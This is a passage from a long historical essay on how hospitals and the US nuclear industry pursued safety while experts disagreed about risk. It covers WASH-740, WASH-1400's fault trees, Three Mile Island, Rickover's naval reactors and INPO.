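This guess looks more plausible now. In 2022, Noel Eldridge and colleagues published the national figures in the third row, which cover 21 kinds of adverse event. Between 2010 and 2019, adverse events per 1,000 hospital stays fell from 218 to 139 for heart attack patients, from 168 to 116 for heart failure, from 195 to 119 for pneumonia and from 204 to 130 for major surgery. For patients with other conditions, the raw rate stayed at 70 from 2012 to 2019, though it fell slightly after the researchers adjusted for differences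 between patients and hospitals. We cannot tell from the study which safety practices, if any, caused the improvement.

The Massachusetts figure is over six times the 3.7 per cent that the Harvard team found in New York in 1984, but Bates and colleagues say the two rates cannot be compared directly. Electronic records leave out less than paper charts did, and reviewers now search them for signs of trouble, such as a treatment that doctors give mainly after a complication. The same researchers conclude in their 2025 review for AHRQ that it is "difficult to say whether we are safer today".

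They are much more confident about catheter infections, which they say have fallen by more than 80 per cent. They credit research into the causes, money for hospitals to work together and, first of all, a reliable way to count the infections. Even this gain was fragile. When COVID-19 filled American intensive care units in the spring of 2020, the rate rose by 28 per cent from a year earlier.

Shojania and Thomas explained in 2013 why a reduction in one kind of harm may not show up in a count of all harms. Preventing falls does nothing about bedsores, and if catheter infections were one harm in fifty, eliminating them would reduce the total by only 2 per cent. They recommended counting the injury a practice is supposed to prevent. This also avoids the unreliable judgements about preventability that had undermined the national death estimates.

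Reformers still differ about the overall result. Leape writes in the preface to *Making Healthcare Safe* (2021) that health workers have "truly saved millions of lives". None of the studies above comes close to supporting that figure. In the foreword to the same book, Berwick writes that the work "is hardly begun". By 2021 the old opponents had moved closer together, and Berwick and Shojania had jointly led an expert panel for the National Patient Safety Foundation. Relias Media's *NPSF Says Patient Safety Still a Serious Concern* quotes the foundation's president as saying that care was "still not nearly as safe as it can and should be".

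### Borrowed tools

The emergency physician Robert Wears and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who had worked with Weick on high-reliability organisations, blamed the slow progress on how medicine had taken up the subject. In *Still Not Safe* (2019), they argue that psychologists, engineers and sociologists helped start the patient-safety movement, but that doctors and managers soon took it over. Hospitals adopted checklists, incident reports and formal investigations of single accidents, but not the theory behind them, which held that safety depends on how people adapt to changing conditions. Medicine continued to treat errors as separate events to count and eliminate by standardising work.

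Wears and Sutcliffe's argument fits Ontario, where hospitals could install a checklist and report on it without changing how a surgical team talked. It fits catheter infections less well, because the precautions that prevented them came from ordinary clinical trials, and standardising the work was a large part of the aim. Wears and Sutcliffe also had no comparable trial in which a hospital run on safety science did better than its neighbours, although the surgical team training comes close. Medicine could not simply have imported the theory either, since safety researchers disagree about how accidents happen.

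Most of the practices that lasted without an agreed explanation did not need one to work. Chlorhexidine kills bacteria whether doctors use it because they believe in it, fear a nurse or have to meet a government target. An oximeter's alarm sounds even if the staff doubt its value. Staff could also see results, either immediately on a screen or within months in infection counts, which gave them a reason to continue.

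Practices were more likely to become empty routines when they worked by changing how people dealt with one another and managers could check only the paperwork. In one English unit, hospital executives sent emails demanding infection data, and a senior nurse said that staff had gone back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted catheters. Michigan had rituals too, but its checklist differed in giving a nurse the power to stop a doctor, and organisers were ready to back her up.

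Agreement about the hazard did not guarantee even the simplest precautions. A junior doctor in England told the researchers about inserting catheters with "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant allowed no other way. By then, hardly anyone in intensive care disputed how the infections arose or how to prevent them, but a trainee who insisted on a gown and drapes could expect a miserable day.

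## How did reactor builders work while experts disagreed about the odds of a meltdown?

Reactor engineers in the 1950s built power plants without agreeing on how likely a meltdown was, and their estimates came to differ by factors of billions. No commercial plant had ever had a meltdown, so the engineers had no accidents to count, whereas airlines could count crashes and hospitals could count infections.

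The experts broadly agreed on how a meltdown would start. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water flowing through the core carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, control rods can stop the splitting almost at once, but the radioactive fragments already in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the American regulator, puts this decay heat at up to 7 per cent of the reactor's output before shutdown. At Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant of the 1960s designed for 1,600 megawatts of heat, that would be up to about 110 megawatts. Unless emergency pumps supply more water, the fuel melts, drops to the bottom of the steel vessel around it and may melt through. The last barrier is then the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete.

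### Safety without odds

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In the late 1940s its safety advisers, under the physicist Edward Teller, relied mainly on keeping people at a distance from reactors. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016) gives their rule, which was that nobody should live within a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts therefore needed a five-mile radius. The advisers defended the rule by citing their own ignorance, but it proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote Washington state site where the government made plutonium.

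In 1950 the same advisers said they would stop worrying about Hanford if somebody could show that a disaster was a one-in-a-million event. General Electric, which ran the site, tried to show this. In 1953 its statistics director proposed calculating the odds of each small failure in a chain and combining them. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its engineers struggled to imagine every path to disaster and did not know statistics, while its statisticians did not know reactors.

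So the AEC approached safety without using odds. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, sums up its approach as design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must withstand, such as a break in a major coolant pipe or the loss of outside electricity. Deterministic design means making pessimistic assumptions about each of these accidents and adding safety margins, without calculating how often the accident would happen. Defence in depth means having several independent barriers, so that no single failure causes disaster. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, emergency pumps can cool them, and a containment building surrounds everything.

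This approach still relied on judgments of likelihood, because somebody had to decide which accidents were credible enough to go on the list. When engineers included a power cut but not a meteor strike, they were judging the odds without writing them down.

### A number nobody could know

In 1957 Congress was considering whether the government should help insure nuclear plants, since private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. It asked for an estimate of what an accident could do, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared one for the AEC. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740, estimated that an accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage in the worst case, if the safety systems failed and the weather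 was unfavourable.

The AEC's 1957 report WASH-740 called the probability of a major reactor accident "exceedingly low". Its educated guess, based on asking experts, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would imply that somebody could know it. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low the probability was. Congress still passed the Price-Anderson Act with little debate, adding $500 million of government insurance, since lawmakers needed to believe only that a catastrophe was possible.

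In 1964 Congressman Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study before the law came up for renewal. Some officials hoped that seven years of better engineering would produce a less alarming result. But reactors had become larger, which made the Brookhaven team's worst case more severe. One calculation gave 45,000 deaths, and the project's leader said an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

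The AEC turned to probability for relief, hiring the Planning Research Corporation to study 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The firm said it was 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This was an upper limit, though later accounts sometimes treat it as the firm's best guess. If the true rate were one in 500, the expected number of catastrophes in 1,500 reactor-years would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. The firm believed the real odds were better but could not tell from its data how much better. At the upper limit, 1,000 reactors would have an average of two catastrophes a year.

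A second estimate combined failure records with expert judgement and put the odds of an accident at a reactor between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The higher figure meant one accident in 100 million years, and the lower meant one in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC's regulators decided that such figures were useless.

The commissioners published neither the damage estimates nor the odds. In June 1965 they sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident was less likely than before but could do more damage. One commissioner, John Palfrey, had told his colleagues that their position looked odd. They were considering reactors in cities, which implied the risk was small enough for residents, while arguing that it was too large for manufacturers to bear without government insurance. Yet when an opponent of nuclear power asked for the new study, Palfrey replied that "no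 new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC released the draft in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

Walker thinks the secrecy did engineers little harm, because the draft contained no major new insight into reactor safety. But it kept outsiders from seeing how weak the evidence was about the likelihood of a meltdown.

### When containment might not hold

Until the mid-1960s, regulators could leave the odds of a meltdown unsettled because they trusted the containment building. They expected it to keep the radioactivity in even if the core melted, unless there was an opening, such as a door someone had left open.

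In the summer of 1966, the AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed plans for large new reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Committee members asked what would happen if the core melted, and the manufacturers had no good answer. Larger cores produced more decay heat, but the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the vessel and then through the concrete floor. This problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel would keep going to China. The fuel might also break the containment by setting off a steam or chemical explosion.

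Nobody disputed that the containment building could fail, but people disagreed about the remedy. The committee wanted designs that could survive a meltdown even if emergency cooling did not work. General Electric, the builder of the planned Dresden reactor, wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that no one would need to plan for a meltdown, and to relax the containment requirements in return. Clifford Beck, the AEC regulators' leading technical expert, objected that the company had missed the value of independent defences that "differ in nature and in objective". Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel, but did not regard it as proven.

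They could all accept better emergency cooling. The committee approved both plants on that basis, with an extra flooding system at Dresden and two independent ones at Indian Point. This was what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The committee saw the new pumps as an improvement to make while engineers looked for ways to survive a meltdown, whereas General Electric saw them as a reason to stop looking.

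The company's view largely prevailed. A task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported in October 1967 that nobody knew enough to be certain containment would survive a meltdown. But it judged existing cooling systems reliable enough to prevent one, and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could cope with molten fuel. Six of its twelve members came from industry. An industry association went further, arguing that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

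The AEC had been planning a small test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, in which engineers would cut off the coolant and let the core melt. In 1967 it changed LOFT's main purpose to testing emergency cooling, on which public safety now depended. The redesign halted most construction for two years, and by 1970 the AEC did not expect the main experiments to begin before late 1974. Meanwhile, it kept licensing large plants, although its own staff had written that existing data did not adequately show that emergency cooling would work.

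The Fermi reactor partially melted down in October 1966, during these arguments. Reactor builders learned less from it than aviators would have learned from an air crash, because the reactor was small and was cooled by liquid sodium instead of water.

The AEC's general design criteria, a list of what every new plant had to achieve, show the change in practice most clearly. The November 1965 draft had 27 criteria, and the July 1967 draft had 70. The new ones dealt largely with vessel failure and loss of coolant. The AEC also extended the single-failure rule, under which a safety system must still work if any one part fails, to emergency power and cooling. But Wellock writes that the 1965 draft had required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". According to Walker, the AEC made the wording vaguer because no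 existing design could meet the stricter requirement.

The number of criteria is a poor measure of how demanding they were. Stephen Hanauer, a member of the advisory committee, called them "pious platitudes" that would bring "no quantum jump in safety". But some had practical effects. After a long argument, the AEC decided that a plant should have two outside power lines for its safety systems instead of one, a precaution people could see the sense in without knowing the odds of a meltdown.

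Overall, regulators became stricter about preventing meltdowns and more lenient about surviving them. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that as a result engineers could no longer say the disaster in WASH-740 was impossible, only that it was very improbable. They had no accepted way to show how improbable it was.

### One chance in 400 trillion

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, raised a different danger, that a reactor might fail to shut down when it needed to. Most reactors have a minor upset about once a year, such as the loss of the pumps that supply water to make steam, and the control rods must then shut the reactor down quickly. Epler estimated that these rapid shutdowns, called scrams, failed about once in every thousand attempts. If the United States built 1,000 reactors, it could therefore expect about one failed scram a year.

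General Electric put the chance of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at 10⁻³, or one in 1,000. Hanauer, by now an AEC adviser, called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and accused the company of using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Tiny probabilities like General Electric's usually come from multiplying the chances that individual devices will fail. If five devices would all have to fail, and each fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing all five is one in a thousand trillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. But this holds only if the failures are independent. If all five contain the same faulty part, they can fail together, and the chance of losing all five is at least the chance that the part is faulty. Epler was concerned about this kind of failure, which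 had already happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a common defect disabled the shutdown relays.

The regulators had the better argument, but an industry article, *Anticipated transients without scram*, later pointed out in reply that the models behind the pessimistic figures predicted significantly more failures than had occurred.

The four reactor manufacturers all maintained that a failed shutdown was not a credible event. Putting the chance at one in 400 trillion is practically the same as saying it can't happen. Parents who disagree about the odds of carbon monoxide poisoning can still agree to buy an alarm, but not if one of them puts the odds at one in 400 trillion. People can easily leave the odds in dispute only while their estimates all justify the same precautions.

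Better emergency cooling had satisfied both sides in 1966, but no remedy for failed shutdowns satisfied them both. Hanauer wrote in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* (July 1979) that the problem had been under discussion for at least ten years and that a resolution "continues to elude our grasp".

The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down a goal for the first time. They wanted the chance of a major accident to be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and the chance of any single type of accident to be no more than one in 10 million. Nobody could check whether a plant met the second target, because even a fleet of 1,000 reactors that exactly met it would average one such accident every 10,000 years.

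### Rasmussen's trees

By 1971 the AEC was under pressure from several sources. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The commissioners refused but promised him a new study. A court had ordered the agency to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the AEC left the worst accidents out of those reviews.

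The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study. Before it began, Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. In May 1973, when he had hardly begun the analysis, Rasmussen won the commissioners over with a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious effects on health was a one-in-a-million event. The full study took three years, cost $3 million, and became known as WASH-1400.

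Its main innovation was to join two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The fault trees give the odds for each branch of the event tree. This was one of the first full examples of probabilistic risk assessment.

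Suppose, using invented numbers, that emergency cooling fails if its pumps have no electricity or if both pumps break down. The pumps have no electricity if the outside supply fails (a chance of 0.01) and the diesel generator does not start (0.1), so the chance of losing power is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each pump has a 0.01 chance of breaking down, so the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Either problem stops the cooling, so the chance that it fails is about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.

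The event tree starts with a broken pipe, which in this example happens once in 1,000 reactor-years. If cooling fails, the core melts, and containment then fails one time in ten.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Odds per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Not needed | No meltdown | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails (0.0011) | Holds (0.9) | Meltdown inside the building | About 1 in 1 million |
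| Fails (0.0011) | Fails (0.1) | Meltdown and release of radioactivity | About 1 in 9 million |

The fault tree also shows where to spend money. A third pump would reduce the chance of cooling failure by only about 9 per cent, while a second diesel generator would reduce it by about 80 per cent. Engineers can trust this comparison even if they are unsure of the exact figures, because loss of power contributes ten times as much to the risk as pump failure.

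The totals are easier to get wrong. A one-in-500 chance that a mechanic has made the same mistake on both pumps nearly triples the odds of a meltdown. An analyst who never thinks of that mistake will not know that the total is wrong.

Rasmussen's team published a draft in August 1974 that put the odds of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times the one in a million that the commissioners had expected.

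| Date | Estimate | Odds per reactor-year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | WASH-740, major accident | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Experts' opinions |
| 1965 | Planning Research, major accident | No more than 1 in 500 | 1,500 reactor-years of operation |
| 1965 | Second estimate for the update | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10¹⁶ | Judgement and failure records |
| 1973 | Rasmussen's first estimate, meltdown with serious health effects | 1 in a million | Likelihood of the vessel failing |
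| 1974 | WASH-1400 draft, any meltdown | 1 in 17,000 | Event trees and fault trees |

The last two figures measure different things, since Rasmussen's team thought most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant. Still, the draft undermined the belief that a meltdown itself was a one-in-a-million event. Small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause were the biggest contributors to the risk, ahead of the huge pipe breaks that engineers had spent years designing against. General Electric had been right to argue in 1966 that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps.

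### The critics and the Lewis review

The public saw a more reassuring version. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and published the final report that year. In the executive summary, it stated that other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. For nuclear plants, this comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. It also compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates. Some commissioners had hoped the study would bury WASH-740, but the study's own worst case was similar. The *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian anti-nuclear group, gives it as 3,300 early deaths, compared with 3,400 in WASH-740 in 1957.

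The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a book-length critique that challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Opponents of nuclear power could also cite NASA's experience. Bartel recounts that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s, then began to back away from them because the numbers were so uncertain, just as the nuclear industry was taking them up.

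Congressman Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought Rasmussen's study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who reported in September 1978 after a year's work. They could not determine whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed he had "greatly understated" the margin of error. His team had examined only two reactors, and only at full power. It had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes or human error, and it had been unrealistically optimistic about how well people near a plant would evacuate. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history, adds that Lewis's group called some of the calculations "indefensible".

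Lewis's group nevertheless thought event trees and fault trees were the best available tools for estimating the odds of an accident, provided there was enough data, and that they had made the study of reactor safety more rational. At the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the two that Rasmussen's team examined, the trees had already exposed a weak link. According to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary* from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant changed its inspections as a result and made one major type of accident 20 times less likely. The factor of 20 is itself a calculation, but an engineer could see the weak link and fix it without believing the study's overall figure.

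The NRC accepted the review in January 1979, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were good enough. This was a reasonable distinction, but newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned the study, and many NRC staff seem to have understood the statement the same way. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen set up the project, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". Two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the staff therefore had good reason to avoid a method they were officially encouraged to use.

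## Did the nuclear industry have a safety culture before Three Mile Island?

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC distanced itself from WASH-1400, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The trouble probably began in the plant's water-purifying equipment, which had been faulty for 18 months. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

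The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure with a cushion of steam. Operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in this tank. With the valve open, water from the reactor rose into the tank, so the gauge showed plenty of water while the core was losing water. The emergency pumps started automatically, but operators had learned never to let the tank fill up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They believed the valve had closed because of a panel light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them ran more than two hours behind.

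This account comes from *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The water around much of the core boiled away and the fuel overheated. Engineers who examined the core in the 1980s found that about half had melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity. At most 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while more than 10 million stayed in the water inside the building. One projection the commission used was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles.

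In 1966 General Electric argued that planning for a meltdown would be unnecessary if emergency cooling were reliable enough. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island worked, but the operators reduced their flow.

### Thirteen months' notice

The sequence of events at Three Mile Island had begun once before, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. No harm resulted because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

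Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that if an earlier incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

At least three other people raised the problem. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest the agency in what the Davis-Besse operators had done, then went directly to two of its commissioners and met them a week before the accident.

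The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse, but listed it under "valve malfunction" and left out the operators' interference with the cooling. NACA's 1928 accident form had a similar fault, since it had no category for cockpit designs that made mistakes more likely. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company had not told its customers. A valve had stuck at Three Mile Island itself a year earlier, and the plant responded by installing the light that later misled its operators.

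The president's commission called the general fault a lack of "closure". People raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure the answers reached the staff who needed them.

### A plant that met the rules

The commission's other findings are just as discouraging when set against the five markers of a safety culture.

| Marker | What the commission found |
| --- | --- |
| Open reporting of failures | Utilities and manufacturers had a financial reason to keep quiet, because a report could lead to stricter rules |
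| A questioning attitude | The pipe below the relief valve had been too hot for weeks, and nobody closed the backup valve as the procedure required |
| Authority to stop work | The plant had no group responsible for acting on safety concerns that employees raised |
| Resources that survive schedule pressure | The utility had too few inspectors to carry out its own inspection plan |
| Learning that changes practice | The training department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants |

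The evidence on authority to stop work is the weakest, because a plant could lack such a group and still let its staff halt a job. The commission also investigated only one accident in depth, and it applied its conclusions to the wider industry only to the extent that the organisations it had studied were typical.

Three Mile Island does not seem to have been an outlier. Its training programme met the NRC's standard, and its trainee operators scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. But the examinations were flawed, because a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass overall. Shortly before the accident, the plant's principal NRC inspector completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

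The NRC's strictest rules applied only to equipment labelled "safety-related". Neither the relief valve nor the backup valve behind it qualified, because each was exempted on the grounds that the other was there. The commission concluded that people in the industry had come to equate compliance with safety, and that the labels had hindered a "comprehensive safety consciousness". The IAEA's experts coined a similar phrase, "safety culture", after Chernobyl. By the standard they later set, the American industry had many safety practices but little safety culture.

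### Too much dispute or too little?

The commission's evidence mostly suggests that shared confidence in the plants, more than the dispute over risk, kept the industry from forming a safety culture. Experts' estimates of the odds of a meltdown had differed by factors of billions, but the commission found that after years in which no plant had hurt a member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony.

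Before Three Mile Island, engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything smaller. But a large break happens so fast that machines have to respond, while a small leak develops slowly and people have to work out what is wrong. The simulator on which Three Mile Island's operators trained could not reproduce the water level rising while pressure fell. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to build up inside the containment building after a large break, but the small leak at Three Mile Island produced enough to burn or explode within ten hours.

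In 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, which were more severe than plants had to be designed to withstand. The requirement was still on hold in 1979, when several instruments at Three Mile Island went off scale and the control room could not display the full range of temperatures in the core. The NRC had also required the plant to make emergency plans for the public only within two miles, but during the accident officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away.

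By then much of the open disagreement came from outside the industry. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes a bitter national debate over nuclear power in the 1970s. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. An executive at a nuclear utility said the film had "no scientific credibility".

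Still, insiders had not all agreed that a meltdown was impossible. Walker notes that experts in the 1950s thought a disaster unlikely but did not rule it out, and that in 1979 supporters of nuclear power still accepted that a major accident could release large amounts of radiation. The four people who gave warnings after Davis-Besse all worked within the nuclear establishment, as did Hanauer, who had spent years disputing the manufacturers' claims about failed shutdowns. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for further study of various accidents, including improbable ones, before Three Mile Island's second reactor went into commercial service. NRC staff classified this as a "generic" issue, meaning one that affected many plants, and licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

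The record therefore suggests that agreement on the hazard came too early, at least in licensing. The NRC licensed plants as if the question of severe accidents were settled, even though insiders could still disagree about it and their doubts could stay on file for years without delaying a licence.

The dispute over WASH-1400's overall estimate also did some damage, because it gave officials a reason to ignore the study's warning about small leaks. But the draft came out in 1974, so regulators had more than four years to act on the warning before the NRC distanced itself from the study. The president's commission also found that officials had neglected emergency planning partly because they did not want to alarm the public, which suggests that controversy made it harder for them to be frank.

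Some of the failures had little to do with any theory of meltdowns. Pipes and valves at Three Mile Island were badly labelled, and during the accident staff spent ten minutes in a highly radioactive area looking for three valves without finding them. After the accident, investigators found boron stalactites more than a foot long hanging from valves at the plant's first reactor.

The oil industry's record suggests that agreement about the hazard would not have been enough to correct such neglect. Nobody in the industry doubted that refineries could explode or wells could blow out. Yet an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 in 2010. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), reports that BP had cut injuries and spills by about 75 per cent since 1999,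 but it had focused much less on preventing explosions. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46 per cent of the rig's crew thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy had been running reactors under much stricter discipline. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led its nuclear propulsion programme for three decades, described his methods to a congressional subcommittee two months after the accident. According to the *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), naval ships had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years without a reactor accident. He designed for the worst credible circumstances "rather than relying on a statistical approach".

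The Navy and the civilian regulators both designed for worst cases without calculating the odds, but Rickover paid far more attention to the people who ran the plants. Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship, with six months of theory followed by training on a working reactor on land. Rickover preferred simple systems that operators controlled directly, and he wanted the reactor to withstand ordinary disturbances without anyone having to act immediately. Independent inspectors signed for each critical step in manufacturing. When a problem appeared at one plant, his staff revised the manuals for all of them.

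Rickover also insisted that one person be responsible for everything from research to repairs. At Three Mile Island, the utility, its parent company, the architect, the manufacturer and the NRC shared responsibility. Babcock & Wilcox helped train the operators, but its instructors did not know exactly which procedures the plant used. Rickover also refused to compromise on shielding. Removing 100 tons of it would have made a typical submarine 2 per cent lighter but exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation.

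He doubted that others could copy his methods piecemeal. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down once asked him for a single procedure for identifying faulty equipment, but the procedure did not solve the problem. English hospitals later had a similar experience with Michigan's catheter checklist.

The Navy's accident record is weaker evidence than it looks. American civilian plants had one serious accident in a little over 400 reactor-years of operation. If naval and civilian reactors had been equally dangerous, the chance of the only accident happening at a civilian plant would still have been nearly one in five.

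Outsiders also had few ways to check what Rickover told them. Congress heard *Rickover Testimony to Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1970) in closed session and published only the unclassified part. Rickover did issue yearly figures on radioactive discharges, and the NRC and its advisory committee reviewed the safety of his ships, but the public could not see how often sailors reported their mistakes or what happened to those who did.

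Rickover's command structure also limits the comparison. He could stop work and have equipment rebuilt despite the cost and delay, and he did not have to sell electricity. He said Congress had backed him throughout, more consistently than the Navy had. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran Three Mile Island, employed people with experience of naval reactors, but hiring them did not give it his authority. Although his programme is good evidence that strict discipline does not require agreement on the odds of an accident, it is weak evidence about whether competing companies can develop a safety culture while they disagree, because Rickover seldom needed his contractors' agreement.

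### "Too serious"

The president's commission included a professor of nuclear engineering, the head of a conservation society, a union president and a resident of the nearby town of Middletown. They declined to consider how safe is "safe enough", a question they thought only the political process could decide. They also could not establish how close the plant had come to catastrophe. They calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held even after a full meltdown, but they had not examined every way the containment might fail.

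The commissioners still reached what they called an overwhelming consensus on what to do. They reasoned that the accident was "too serious" to let happen again, whether or not it had come close to catastrophe, and that preventing another would require changes in organisation, procedures and, "above all", attitudes. This incompletely theorized agreement was much more specific than a declaration that safety comes first. The commission wanted every nuclear utility to have a separate safety group reporting to senior managers, operators to graduate from accredited training institutions, and the industry to collect and share operating experience from all its plants. The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, likewise concluded in 1980 that the main deficiencies were in management, not equipment.

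By the time the commission reported in October 1979, the utilities had already created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* cites the political scientist Joseph Rees, who found four themes in the commission's recommendations: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. Utilities could work on all of these without agreeing on the odds of a meltdown.

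INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to review each plant, and presents the findings to the chief executive in person. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* in World Nuclear News, an industry outlet. A plant's rating also affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer, so even an executive who thinks a meltdown is unlikely has a financial reason to want a good review.

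In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats INPO as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' motive, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. By the industry's own figures, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO cannot take all the credit for this large improvement, because the NRC was imposing new rules and utilities were buying better simulators over the same period. The extensive checking and internal rivalry that the Berkeley researchers found at Diablo Canyon in 1989 are more direct evidence that attitudes could change, though they come from only one plant.

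Old habits also persisted after Three Mile Island. In 1987 Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, complained that regulators were still adding safety devices wherever they could, although each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and may create a new hazard. Staff at Davis-Besse had seen deposits from leaking boric acid for years before workers discovered in 2002 that the acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

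### The return of WASH-1400

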